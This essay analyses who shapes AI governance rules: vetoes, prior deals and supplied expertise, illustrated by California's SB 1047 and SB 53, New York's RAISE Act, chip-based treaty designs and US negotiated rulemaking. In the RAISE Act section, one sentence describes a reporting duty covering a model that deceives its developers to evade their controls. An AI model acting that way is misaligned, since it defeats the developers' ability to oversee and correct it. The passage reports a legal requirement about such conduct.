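The proposer can't do this to a member whose consent is essential. Vetoes are also worth more to patient members, who can wait for a better offer. According to the notes, vetoes stop mattering when the right to propose is distributed very unequally.

A veto can become extremely valuable if bargaining never ends. Nunnari (2011), in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, modelled a committee that repeatedly divides a sum of money. In each round a randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the previous division stands if the proposal fails. A majority can take money from any ordinary member, but the veto holder can refuse any division that reduces its own share, so over time it ends up with nearly everything. This is the best formal support for the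 view that the parties who can block decide, although the model concerns dividing money.

Some researchers want to add vetoes to AI governance because a veto lets its holder stop a project, which is also why others worry about vetoes. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that ethics reviews of AI research don't prevent its military use because reviewers can document a risk but can't stop a project. They propose committees with a formal veto over transfer and deployment. Thresholds set in advance would trigger the veto, and there would be a right of appeal.

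Sahoo and colleagues' supporting model assumes much of its conclusion. It sets the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce at 100% whenever a veto exists. Without a veto, the share is only about 13% for a chain of six actors. The model leaves out the possibility that the committee refuses to use its veto, or that the people it oversees choose its members, although Sahoo and colleagues list capture by hostile actors as a risk.

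Hirsch and Shotts (2015) offer a more careful argument for vetoes in *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship*. In their model, a proposal has a quality as well as a position on the scale, and everyone benefits from higher quality. For example, a better test might find the same problems at lower cost. Improving a proposal takes effort, and proposers make that effort only if they need to win someone over.

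Suppose the rule stands at 3, the developer's ideal, and a safety institute with an ideal of 6 wants to raise it to 5. In the model, a party's loss is the square of its distance from its ideal, so the move raises the developer's loss by 4 units. If the developer has a veto, the institute must design a test good enough to give everyone 4 units of benefit. A regulator with an ideal of 4 is equally far from 3 and 5, so it would have accepted a test without that benefit. It gains 4 units because the developer has a veto.

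This works only if the proposer is skilled and strongly dislikes the current rule. Hirsch and Shotts find that vetoes cause harmful gridlock when the people who could write a better rule are fairly happy with the existing one. A developer that knows its own models best and already likes the rule fits that description closely.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed a different one a year later. Comparing the two bills gives a rough sense of how what legislators wanted differed from what the governor would accept.

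State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the earlier bill, SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the June 2024 version, which covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. The bill would have required developers to assess each model before releasing it, and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The committee considered the requirements "not onerous" because they broadly matched procedures developers already claimed to follow.

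The Assembly passed the bill in late August by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). That was five votes short of the 54 needed in the 80-member house to override a veto, so the bill would have been hard to enact without the governor's consent.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a high-profile California AI bill on September 29, 2024. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had opposed it. These opponents had no veto themselves, but to stop the bill they needed to persuade only Newsom.

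In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for his veto. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and promised to work with legislators, experts and academics on another approach.

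The default without SB 1047 was no rule. Legal Dive quoted Wiener's complaint that companies would "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". The governor's veto greatly helped any developer that preferred no state law to SB 1047. It would have helped much less if a stricter federal rule had been waiting to take effect.

Newsom then turned to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by the academics Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Its final report, published in June 2025, favoured more disclosure by developers, a system for reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The group could only advise, but because the governor had asked for its advice, the report gave legislators a better idea of what he might sign.

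Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 (June 2024 version) | SB 53 (as enacted in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developer writes one and sends it to a new state division | Large developers publish a framework and must follow it |
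| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Required from 2028 | Not required |
| Safety incidents | Developers report them to the new division | Developers report them to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Companies that rent out computing power | Must identify large customers and be able to cut them off | No such duty |
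| New oversight board | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

Legislators amended SB 1047 again before passing it, so the June version differs somewhat from the one Newsom vetoed. The final bill still had the shutdown requirement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and Newsom mentioned both the board and the duties on computing providers in his veto message. Under the June version, a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to develop could have brought a $10 million penalty, ten times the maximum in SB 53.

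The veto stopped SB 1047, and California had no law of this kind until SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It is also reasonable to credit the veto with part of the move from restrictions to disclosure, since Wiener wrote both bills and a change of proposer can't explain the difference. In Cameron and McCarty's models, a proposer who has overestimated what a veto holder will accept makes concessions like these. A blame game is less likely, because Wiener and Newsom belong to the same party.

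But the new bill did not follow the governor's stated objections very closely. He had criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, and SB 53 also concentrates on them. It reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and those duties still do not depend on whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. The main concession was to require less of the same companies, which is closer to what the industry wanted than to what the governor asked for in his veto message. The models also predict small concessions on important bills, but these were substantial.

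Other causes could account for much of the change. Legislators had the working group's report, and the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks. Legislators also cut audits and penalties from SB 53 during its passage, with the business groups' objections in mind. They might have made the same cuts under a governor who had never vetoed a bill. No one can observe what SB 53 would have contained without the veto. SB 1047 may also have been milder than its supporters wanted because they expected the governor to oppose it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, and that New York was considering its own bill at the time.

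### Vetoes among several governments

When several governments make a rule together, each wants protection against the others, and a veto is the easiest protection to agree on. Two proposals for international AI rules show the drawbacks of a veto and how designers try to reduce them.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting the rules into AI chips. A secure processor on each chip would check that the chip's owner follows an agreed set of rules, and governments would change them by approving software updates. In the basic design, chips accept an update only after every member of a small group of major states or blocs has digitally signed it.

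Aarne and Petrie chose unanimity to prevent abuse, since it stops any group of states from writing a rule aimed at another. They accept that it makes the system slower, and that the approver most tolerant of risk largely determines how strict the rules can be. Suppose three governments prefer strictness levels of 3, 6 and 8, and the current rule is 4. The government at 3 refuses any increase. If new evidence raises every preferred level by 1, that government wants exactly 4, so the rule still doesn't move. If a change needed only two votes, the other governments, now at 7 and 9, could agree on any stricter rule up to 10.

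Updates also expire, perhaps after three months, so that nobody can keep using old rules. Without a further safeguard, every chip would lock down if the approvers failed to agree on the next update. Tsebelis noted that the ability to reach a decision matters most when failing to decide causes harm instead of leaving the existing policy in place, and a worldwide shutdown of AI chips would be an extreme case. An approver that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.

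Aarne and Petrie therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules. The existing rules become the default, and a single approver can no longer extract concessions by threatening a lockdown. With only three approvers, though, two could still refuse an extension together and make demands of the third.

The main alternative is approval by *k* of *n* votes. If a rule needs 5 votes out of 7, a state must control at least 3 votes to block it alone. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on that many, since other states could otherwise vote together to restrict a type of chip or model that only one state uses. They also suggest that some large multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. A developer with a vote would have a formal say over international rules, which it does not have over California's statutes, but one vote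 in seven would not be enough to block a rule alone.

A fallback called the baseline ruleset could make it easier for states to give up their vetoes. The chips would always allow some uses, such as computing below a certain scale, whatever the voters decided later. A state that lost a vote could reject the new rules and fall back on this baseline. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. However, they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely, and they consider the baseline very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

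If Anyone Builds It's *Treaty Revision Process*, an article of a draft treaty on advanced AI, divides changes by subject. Any member state may propose an amendment, but at least a third of members must support considering it, and all members must accept it. If the treaty's Executive Council recommends the amendment, it takes effect unless a member rejects it within 90 days. Every state keeps its veto under this shortcut, but silence counts as consent.

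The treaty's technical secretariat can change definitions and methods of implementation more easily, with a majority vote of the Executive Council. The right to propose amendments is very widely shared, but amendments are hard to adopt, while a much smaller group can make these other changes and no single state can stop them.

| Design | Who must approve a change | Who can block it alone | What applies if they don't agree |
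|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rules, basic design | Every approver | Any approver | Current rules, if enough approvers extend them; otherwise a lockdown |
| Chip rules, *k* of *n* with a baseline | Holders of *k* votes | Only a state with more than *n* − *k* votes | Current rules if extended; otherwise the baseline |
| Draft treaty, amendments | Every member state | Any member state | Existing treaty |
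| Draft treaty, definitions and methods | Secretariat and a majority of the Executive Council | The secretariat, but no single member state | Existing definitions and methods |

The faster route lets the rules keep up with the technology, but it also makes the boundary between definitions and amendments important. If a definition determines which training runs the treaty restricts, the secretariat and the council could greatly change the treaty's reach without amending its main text. The draft requires a full amendment for any "fundamental" revision to an article's purpose, but the revision article leaves open who decides whether a revision is fundamental. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 set a firmer limit. From 2027, a state division could have changed the computing power threshold for models covered by the law, but only legislators could have changed the $100 million cost threshold.

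## The view that agreements made beforehand decide

California's legislators passed SB 1047 without a promise that Governor Newsom would sign it. They could have agreed on the text with him before voting. Such an agreement goes further than softening a proposal for fear of a refusal, because the parties talk to each other and make promises. People who hold this view think the later steps mostly record what was agreed.

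Their best evidence comes from the European Union, where the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can each consider a law up to three times. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025), the two institutions agreed on 89% of laws at the first reading in the 2014–2019 term and 86% in the next, usually after negotiators had settled the text in private. They passed the remaining 14% in the later term early in the second reading. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* records no third reading for more than ten years.

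### Why parties settle early and what holds them to it

Legislators who expect a veto have a reason to negotiate with the governor first. Suppose a legislature's ideal rule is 7 on the strictness scale, a governor's is 3, and the default is 0. The governor will sign anything up to 6. If the legislators misjudge that limit and pass a 7, the governor vetoes it and the default of 0 stays in place, although both sides would have preferred 5. Talks can prevent that loss, though they can fail if either side bluffs.

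Another reason is that a bill sent back and forth between two chambers may not pass before the session or term ends.

Parties also want protection against amendments, especially when they have traded one issue for another. Suppose one chamber accepts a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents in return for lower fines. If the other chamber then votes to restore the higher fines, the first has no reason to keep the deadline. Negotiators therefore ask their colleagues to accept or reject the whole text. This turns an open rule into nearly a closed one, and gives the negotiators much of the advantage that a sole proposer has in the setter model.

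Courts rarely enforce promises about future legislation, so the parties need another reason to keep them. Agreements are easiest to keep when neither side has to act first, for example when two chambers vote on the same text and it becomes law only if both approve. Keeping them is harder when one side must trust the other. If the governor signs the 7 because legislators have promised to cut it to 5 next year, the default becomes 7, which the legislators wanted all along, so on that bill alone they would do better to break the promise. They have reason to keep it if they will need the governor's signature on other bills. A pre-agreement is therefore most likely to break when a negotiator is about to leave office, or when the deal needs the votes of people who took no part in the talks.

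### Trilogues in the European Union

A trilogue is a negotiation between the Parliament and the Council, with the European Commission present. It usually proceeds as follows:

1. The Commission proposes a law. A committee of the Parliament and the governments in the Council each settle a negotiating position.
2. Small teams meet in private. The rapporteur, the member of Parliament responsible for the law, leads one team, and the government that holds the Council's rotating presidency leads the other. Commission officials explain their proposal and suggest compromises.
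3. The teams work through a table with the Commission's proposal and the two positions in adjacent columns. They write the compromise wording in a fourth column.
4. Once they have a complete text, the member states' ambassadors endorse it. Their chair writes to the Parliament that the Council will approve the text if the Parliament adopts it unchanged.
5. The Parliament votes, and then the Council does.

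The letter in step 4 gives members of the Parliament a reason not to change the deal. They still have the formal right to amend the text, but an amendment releases the Council from its promise. Negotiators settled the original AI Act this way in December 2023, and the Council held its final vote in May 2024.

A deal can still fail at the formal vote if the negotiators have misjudged their own side. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on a directive that would make large companies responsible for human rights and environmental abuses in their supply chains. Germany and Italy, among others, then withheld their support, and the Council lacked the votes to approve it. The governments accepted the directive only after raising its thresholds from 500 to 1,000 employees and from €150 million to €450 million in turnover.

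Trilogues get laws passed quickly, but they leave outsiders little to respond to. The positions in the first three columns are generally public, while the compromises in the fourth often become known only when the teams have finished. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the EU's General Court held that the Parliament could not have a general rule against releasing the fourth column during negotiations. AI companies have no seat in a trilogue, so they must lobby the negotiators.

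### Negotiated rulemaking in the United States

US federal agencies have a procedure that lets companies help draft proposed regulations. Normally, an agency publishes a proposed regulation, takes public comments, and publishes the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* points out that the law on this process does not specify how an agency should develop its proposal or whom it should involve. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency asks the affected parties to draft the proposal together.

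Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, an agency identifies the interests that a rule would affect and announces a committee to represent them. Anyone who feels unrepresented can apply to join, but the committee normally has at most 25 members. The agency also has a seat, and a neutral facilitator runs the meetings. Unless the committee chooses another definition, consensus requires every member to agree, so any member can block it. If the committee reaches consensus, the agency is supposed to publish the agreed text as its proposal, as far as its legal duties allow. The public then comments as usual.

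Industry groups take part directly in negotiating rules. Siegler, who wrote *Regulatory Negotiations and Other Rulemaking Processes*, represented the American Petroleum Institute in a negotiation run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and so helped draft a rule for the oil industry's own regulator to propose. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the negotiating committee's result does not bind the agency, which keeps the right to formally propose the rule and the right to approve it.

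#### Does negotiation save time and prevent lawsuits?

Philip Harter, a lawyer whose 1982 report to a federal advisory body helped launch the procedure, expected negotiation to reduce conflict, delay and cost. People who had helped write a rule would have less reason to sue over it.

*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) found little sign of these benefits at the EPA. Rules took nearly three years on average with or without negotiation. Opponents challenged 6 of the 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with about a quarter of all EPA rules, according to Government Executive's *Study* (1998). If each negotiated rule had the same one-in-four chance of being challenged, the expected number of challenges would be three, and six or more would occur by luck only about 5% of the time.

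Coglianese's explanation was that negotiation creates "new sources of conflict" and raises participants' hopes too high. They can disagree about who belongs on the committee, what the consensus means, and whether the agency has kept to it. He advised Congress and the president to discourage agencies from using the procedure.

Harter replied that the study had measured the wrong things, because the average duration included delays unrelated to the negotiations and many of the lawsuits were minor or soon settled. *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (Coglianese 2001) answered him at length. Twelve rules are too few to settle the matter, and agencies may choose negotiation for rules that are unusually easy or unusually contentious.

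Neil Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed people who had taken part in EPA rulemakings and found that those in negotiated rulemakings learned more and were more satisfied with the rule and the process. This is evidence that negotiation can produce more workable rules, even if it doesn't produce them faster. But participants are not neutral judges of a rule they helped write, and their satisfaction is little evidence of how the rule affected people who did not take part.

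#### USA Group Loan Services v. Riley

In 1996 a federal appeals court had to decide whether regulated companies could hold an agency to a consensus. Congress had told the Department of Education to negotiate new rules for companies that administer student loans. The companies claimed that an official had promised during the talks to follow any consensus unless there were compelling reasons not to. The department had also presented a draft that capped the companies' liability for mistakes at the fees they earned. It later dropped the cap, and the companies sued, arguing that the department had negotiated in bad faith.

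In *USA Group Loan Services v. Riley*, the court ruled against them. Judge Richard Posner wrote that the official's promise sounded like an "abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated". He found nothing in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act that made the promise enforceable, whether or not it was proper. If an agency had to keep such a promise, the public comments that followed would be pointless because they could not change the agency's decision. Negotiation under the Act was therefore a form of consultation before the ordinary rulemaking procedure.

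An AI developer on such a committee would be in the same position. It could help write the proposal, and an agency that had spent months in talks might be reluctant to abandon it. But the developer could not force the agency to adopt it. An agency that often broke its word would probably find fewer companies willing to negotiate, but that risk would constrain it less than a court order.

### Signing now and amending later in New York

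New York's governor can sign a bill on the condition that legislators pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, changing the first. Usually only the governor, the leaders of the two chambers, the bill's sponsors and their staffs take part in the talks over these amendments, according to *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by Reinvent Albany, which campaigns for more open state government.

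The legislature usually passes its bills by June. By custom, it then holds each bill until the governor asks for it. The governor then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act. Governors often request controversial bills in December. For example, the legislature passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December 22 to request the bill and then vetoed it.

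If the two sides agree on changes, the governor signs the original bill and describes the changes in a memo. The sponsors introduce the changes as a chapter amendment in the new year, both chambers pass it, and the governor signs it, usually by March. Until then the original bill is the law. The promise to amend it is not legally binding, but Reinvent Albany knew of no chapter amendment that anyone had stopped.

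These promises have survived a change of majority. When Democrats took over the state Senate in 2019, legislators passed six amendments agreed on the year before, though the original bills all had nearly unanimous support. A change of governor is a greater danger to them. Andrew Cuomo signed none of the amendments that his predecessor, David Paterson, had requested.

Hochul has used the procedure heavily. In *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, Bragg and Mellins (2024) found that she had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice Cuomo's rate, and vetoed about one in eight. Democrats had enough seats to override her vetoes but had never done so, which made the veto stronger in practice than the formal rules suggest. One former legislator called an override "the nuclear option" because governors have many ways to retaliate.

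Chapter amendments can save a bill that would otherwise fail, but they can also remove its main provision. One bill would have created a public database of the people who own limited liability companies. After a real estate lobbying group raised concerns about identity theft, Hochul's office had the database removed from the bill, leaving the information available only to law enforcement and regulators. Reinvent Albany, which had supported the bill, said it would have preferred a veto, because the public would then have understood what had happened. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, the bill's Senate sponsor, thought that a weakened law was better than none and that legislators could return to the issue later.

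The talks sometimes fail. Hochul twice offered sweeping changes to the Grieving Families Act late in the year and refused to negotiate further. The legislature rejected the changes both times, and she vetoed the bill.

### The RAISE Act

New York's law on frontier developers, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, went through this procedure. Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. The text as passed (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) would have required large developers to publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents, and would have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

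#### Attempts to shape it

According to Transformer's October 2025 article *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores gave the leading AI companies a draft of the RAISE Act for comment around October 2024 and another in December 2024, before he introduced the bill. He said some responded with "very substantive engagement". Others, particularly Californian venture capital groups, offered no edits and later spent money to defeat the bill.

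The American Innovators Network, a lobby group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other bills. Its Google ads on the RAISE Act appeared more than 6 million times. The AI developer Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time that July, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). The registration does not show which changes Anthropic sought.

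Both sides raised money for Hochul. Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that Tech:NYC, the city's technology industry association, and Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Bores held one that raised $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had no effect on government decisions. In a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), parents urged Hochul to sign the bill as passed. Some of them had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots and social media.

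#### From stalemate to agreement

In December 2025 Hochul's office sent legislators a draft that replaced the whole bill with California's SB 53, almost word for word. Tech:NYC had asked for a law closer to California's. Its president, Julie Samuels, argued in Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) that matching laws in the two states would amount to a national standard. Legislators took the draft as a final offer and would not accept a straight copy of California's law. The governor's deadline was December 19, and a veto looked likely.

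The setter model helps explain why legislators could refuse. The large developers already had to comply with SB 53 in California, so a New York copy would have added little beyond letting New York's attorney general punish violations too. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing that version and vetoing the bill. Legislators therefore had little to lose from a veto, and Hochul had to offer more if she wanted a law. She may well have wanted one, since she was presenting New York as a leader on AI while the federal government tried to restrict state laws.

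The two sides reached a deal, and Hochul signed the original bill on December 19. The table compares that bill and her proposal with the amendment that followed.

| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Governor's proposal, December 2025 | Amendment signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
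| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No such clause | No such clause |
| Safety document | Describes reasonable protections against critical harm | Describes the developer's general approach | Describes in detail how the developer handles each subject |
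| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk |
| Report required on a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The final law follows Hochul's text on which companies it covers and whether it can stop a release. The legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and some of the detail in the safety document, and the two sides compromised on penalties. Bores said in City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) that the result proved AI safety laws can go further than SB 53.

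Both versions set a 72-hour deadline, but the amendment makes a significant concession on what developers must report. The June bill would have required them to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, theft alone counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers must still report a model that deceives them to evade their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

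The legislators also obtained a new office in the Department of Financial Services, whose running costs the large developers must pay. Unlike its Californian counterpart, the office can consider additional reporting and publication requirements. Some of New York's rules will therefore depend on later agency decisions, which can require more disclosure than the December negotiators did.

#### How well the agreement held

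Legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, finished passing it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the stricter June text, which was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after the December signing, and moved the effective date to January 1, 2027. If legislators had broken their promise, developers would have faced the original ban on dangerous releases and penalties of up to $30 million, and Hochul could not have enacted her preferred text alone.

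Legislators kept the agreement, as they apparently always had. Hochul signed 713 bills and vetoed 140 in 2025, according to City & State, so they had many reasons to stay on good terms with her. The final text also matches the main terms reported in December, though it differs in at least one detail. Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a model that an unrelated party has modified. The amendment contains no such clause.

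The case is good evidence that an agreement made beforehand can settle a law's content. New York's 213 legislators approved one text in June and a very different one by March because a handful of people had made a deal in between. The case is weaker evidence that such agreements are a separate source of power. Hochul took part in the talks because she could veto the bill, and the legislative leaders took part because she needed their votes for an amendment. The final terms followed from the rights to veto and vote, and from what each side expected if the talks failed.

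The developers had no such right, but they got much of what the industry had asked for. The public radio station WAMC (2025) reported that industry lobbyists had pressed Hochul to remove the ban on releasing dangerous models and that she had agreed. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California. That doesn't prove that lobbying decided the outcome. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that Hochul's draft went further than the association had sought. In her signing memo, Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

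Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart because the talks were private. The public learned of Hochul's December draft from people who had seen it and spoke to reporters. The parents who wrote to her on December 12 were asking for a bill she had already proposed to replace, and they had no formal way to comment on the replacement.

The December agreement also does not prevent further changes, and a developer that was satisfied with it has no veto over a new bill. In September 2026, Hochul said that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

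## The view that whoever supplies the text and expertise decides

On this view, the people who write a rule and supply the facts behind it have more say over its content than the people who vote on it. Officials with formal rights often start from wording that someone else wrote, and they have little time to examine it. When Governor Hochul wanted a different RAISE Act, her office sent legislators a near copy of California's law. She signed or vetoed more than 850 bills in 2025, far more than any legislator could have studied closely.

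The case is strongest for technical rules. Suppose a regulator wants to set the level of capability at which a developer must tighten its security. It needs to know which tests measure that capability, how much the results vary between runs, and what the extra security costs. The developer has run the tests on models that nobody outside the company has seen. In the setter model, the regulator knows its own ideal point. Here it may not, and then even an open rule would help it little.

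### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) turned this idea into a model of a boss and a subordinate. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. The boss can always overrule the subordinate, but has no good reason to if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

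In this version of the model, the regulator is the boss and the developer is the subordinate. There are several possible rules, and at first neither party knows which are good. Each investigates and learns either everything it needs or nothing. The regulator succeeds with probability *E* and the developer with probability *e*. If the regulator learns the facts, it picks its favourite rule, whatever the developer recommends. If only the developer learns them, it recommends its own favourite and the regulator accepts. If neither learns them, neither risks a change.

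The developer's preference therefore prevails over the regulator's with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. The table shows the results when *e* is 0.9.

| Who learns the facts | What happens | Probability if *E* = 0.2 | Probability if *E* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator, whether or not the developer does | Regulator's favourite | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Only the developer | Developer's favourite | 0.72 | 0.36 |
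| Neither | Default | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The formal rights are the same in both columns, but the better-informed regulator halves the developer's real authority.

This result assumes that an uninformed regulator accepts the advice. In the model, it does so because a blind guess could be disastrous, while the developer's preferred option always does the regulator some good. Suppose that option is worth, on average, half as much to the regulator as the regulator's own preferred option. When *E* is 0.2, a regulator that takes advice gets 56% of the best possible benefit on average, and one that ignores advice gets 20%. A developer can therefore have considerable real authority and still leave the regulator better off than if it had ignored the advice.

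The assumption fails if the two sides' interests overlap less. In Ali, Mihm and Siga's cherry-picking example, the approver refused everything because it expected to lose from whatever the proposer had picked. A developer does not control a regulator that distrusts it and finds the default acceptable, no matter how little the regulator knows.

Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, including a boss with too much to supervise, a decision that can't wait, and several bosses who must all agree before they intervene. For example, outside examiners who first see a thesis when it is finished usually have to accept it. A small AI regulator that must judge a new model every few months meets the first two conditions.

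Becoming better informed also has drawbacks for the regulator. The developer has less reason to investigate if the regulator will probably overrule it, and it may share less of what it finds if their interests differ sharply. The weaker incentive to investigate is probably a small problem with frontier developers, which have to study their models anyway to build and sell them. The risk that developers will share less is a good argument for making disclosure a duty.

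### Lobbying as a subsidy

Legislators are short of time and staff as well as knowledge, and *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) bases a theory of lobbying on that shortage. Lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, and earlier theories don't explain why. Those theories held that groups exchange campaign donations for votes or change legislators' minds with information.

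The trade theory has other problems. Thomas Stratmann estimated in 1998 that farm groups had bought votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180, an implausibly low price. Many think tanks and public interest groups have no money to give to campaigns, yet legislators' offices regularly ask them for help.

Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists subsidise their allies with policy information, political intelligence and labour. Suppose a legislator wants to pass one bill on AI incidents and another on housing. Each takes 80 hours of staff work, and the staff have 100 hours, so the legislator can finish only one. If a lobbyist supplies a draft and research that cut the work on the AI bill to 20 hours, the legislator can finish both, without having changed their opinion of either.

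*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* presents a theory but no new data, though the theory fits findings that older theories explain poorly. It also implies a limit on what a supplier of text can achieve, because a subsidy helps an ally introduce and promote a bill, but the ally still needs the votes of colleagues who may disagree. Critics of a developer can give their own allies the same kind of help, if they have the staff.

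Companies can also use subsidies against a regulator. In *What Happens After the Alarm?*, Hall and Miler (2008) applied the theory to members of Congress who challenge agencies' decisions. Such challenges take a lot of work and bring a legislator little reward, so lobbyists do part of the work for legislators who share their view.

### Model bills

A model bill is a finished text that an outside group offers to legislators in many states. The best-known supplier is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists founded in 1973. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) describes how it works. About 2,000 state legislators, roughly a third of the national total, belong to ALEC, along with several hundred companies. Legislators pay $50 a year and companies pay $7,000 to $25,000. Task forces of legislators and corporate members draft the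 bills, and the corporate members have sometimes killed drafts that most of the legislators on the task force preferred.

Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a legislator he would take ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

Hertel-Fernandez combined leaked ALEC documents with a survey of state legislators, both from 1995, to find out where the bills passed. States were more likely to enact them when legislators spent less time on policy and had fewer staff and other resources. Conservative states, and those whose legislators saw business as their constituency, also enacted more. Republicans and junior members were the most likely to sponsor them. These findings fit both theories, because legislators with few resources have a low *E* and the subsidy goes to people who already agree.

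Later researchers counted the bills on a larger scale. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin trained software to match nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They estimated that legislators had derived 10,370 bills from the proposals and enacted 1,573 of them, or 15%. In 2019 the Center for Public Integrity, USA TODAY and The Arizona Republic reported on a search of nearly 1 million bills from an eight-year period. It found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills of all kinds, including liberal ones. More than 2,100 of the copied bills, about 21%, became law. The search could not detect bills that expressed a borrowed idea in different words.

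Most model bills fail, which is a problem for the view that the supplier of the text decides, but so do most bills of any kind. Neither count includes the passage rate for similar bills that legislators wrote themselves, so the figures show how widely legislators copy but not how much a ready-made text improves a bill's chances.

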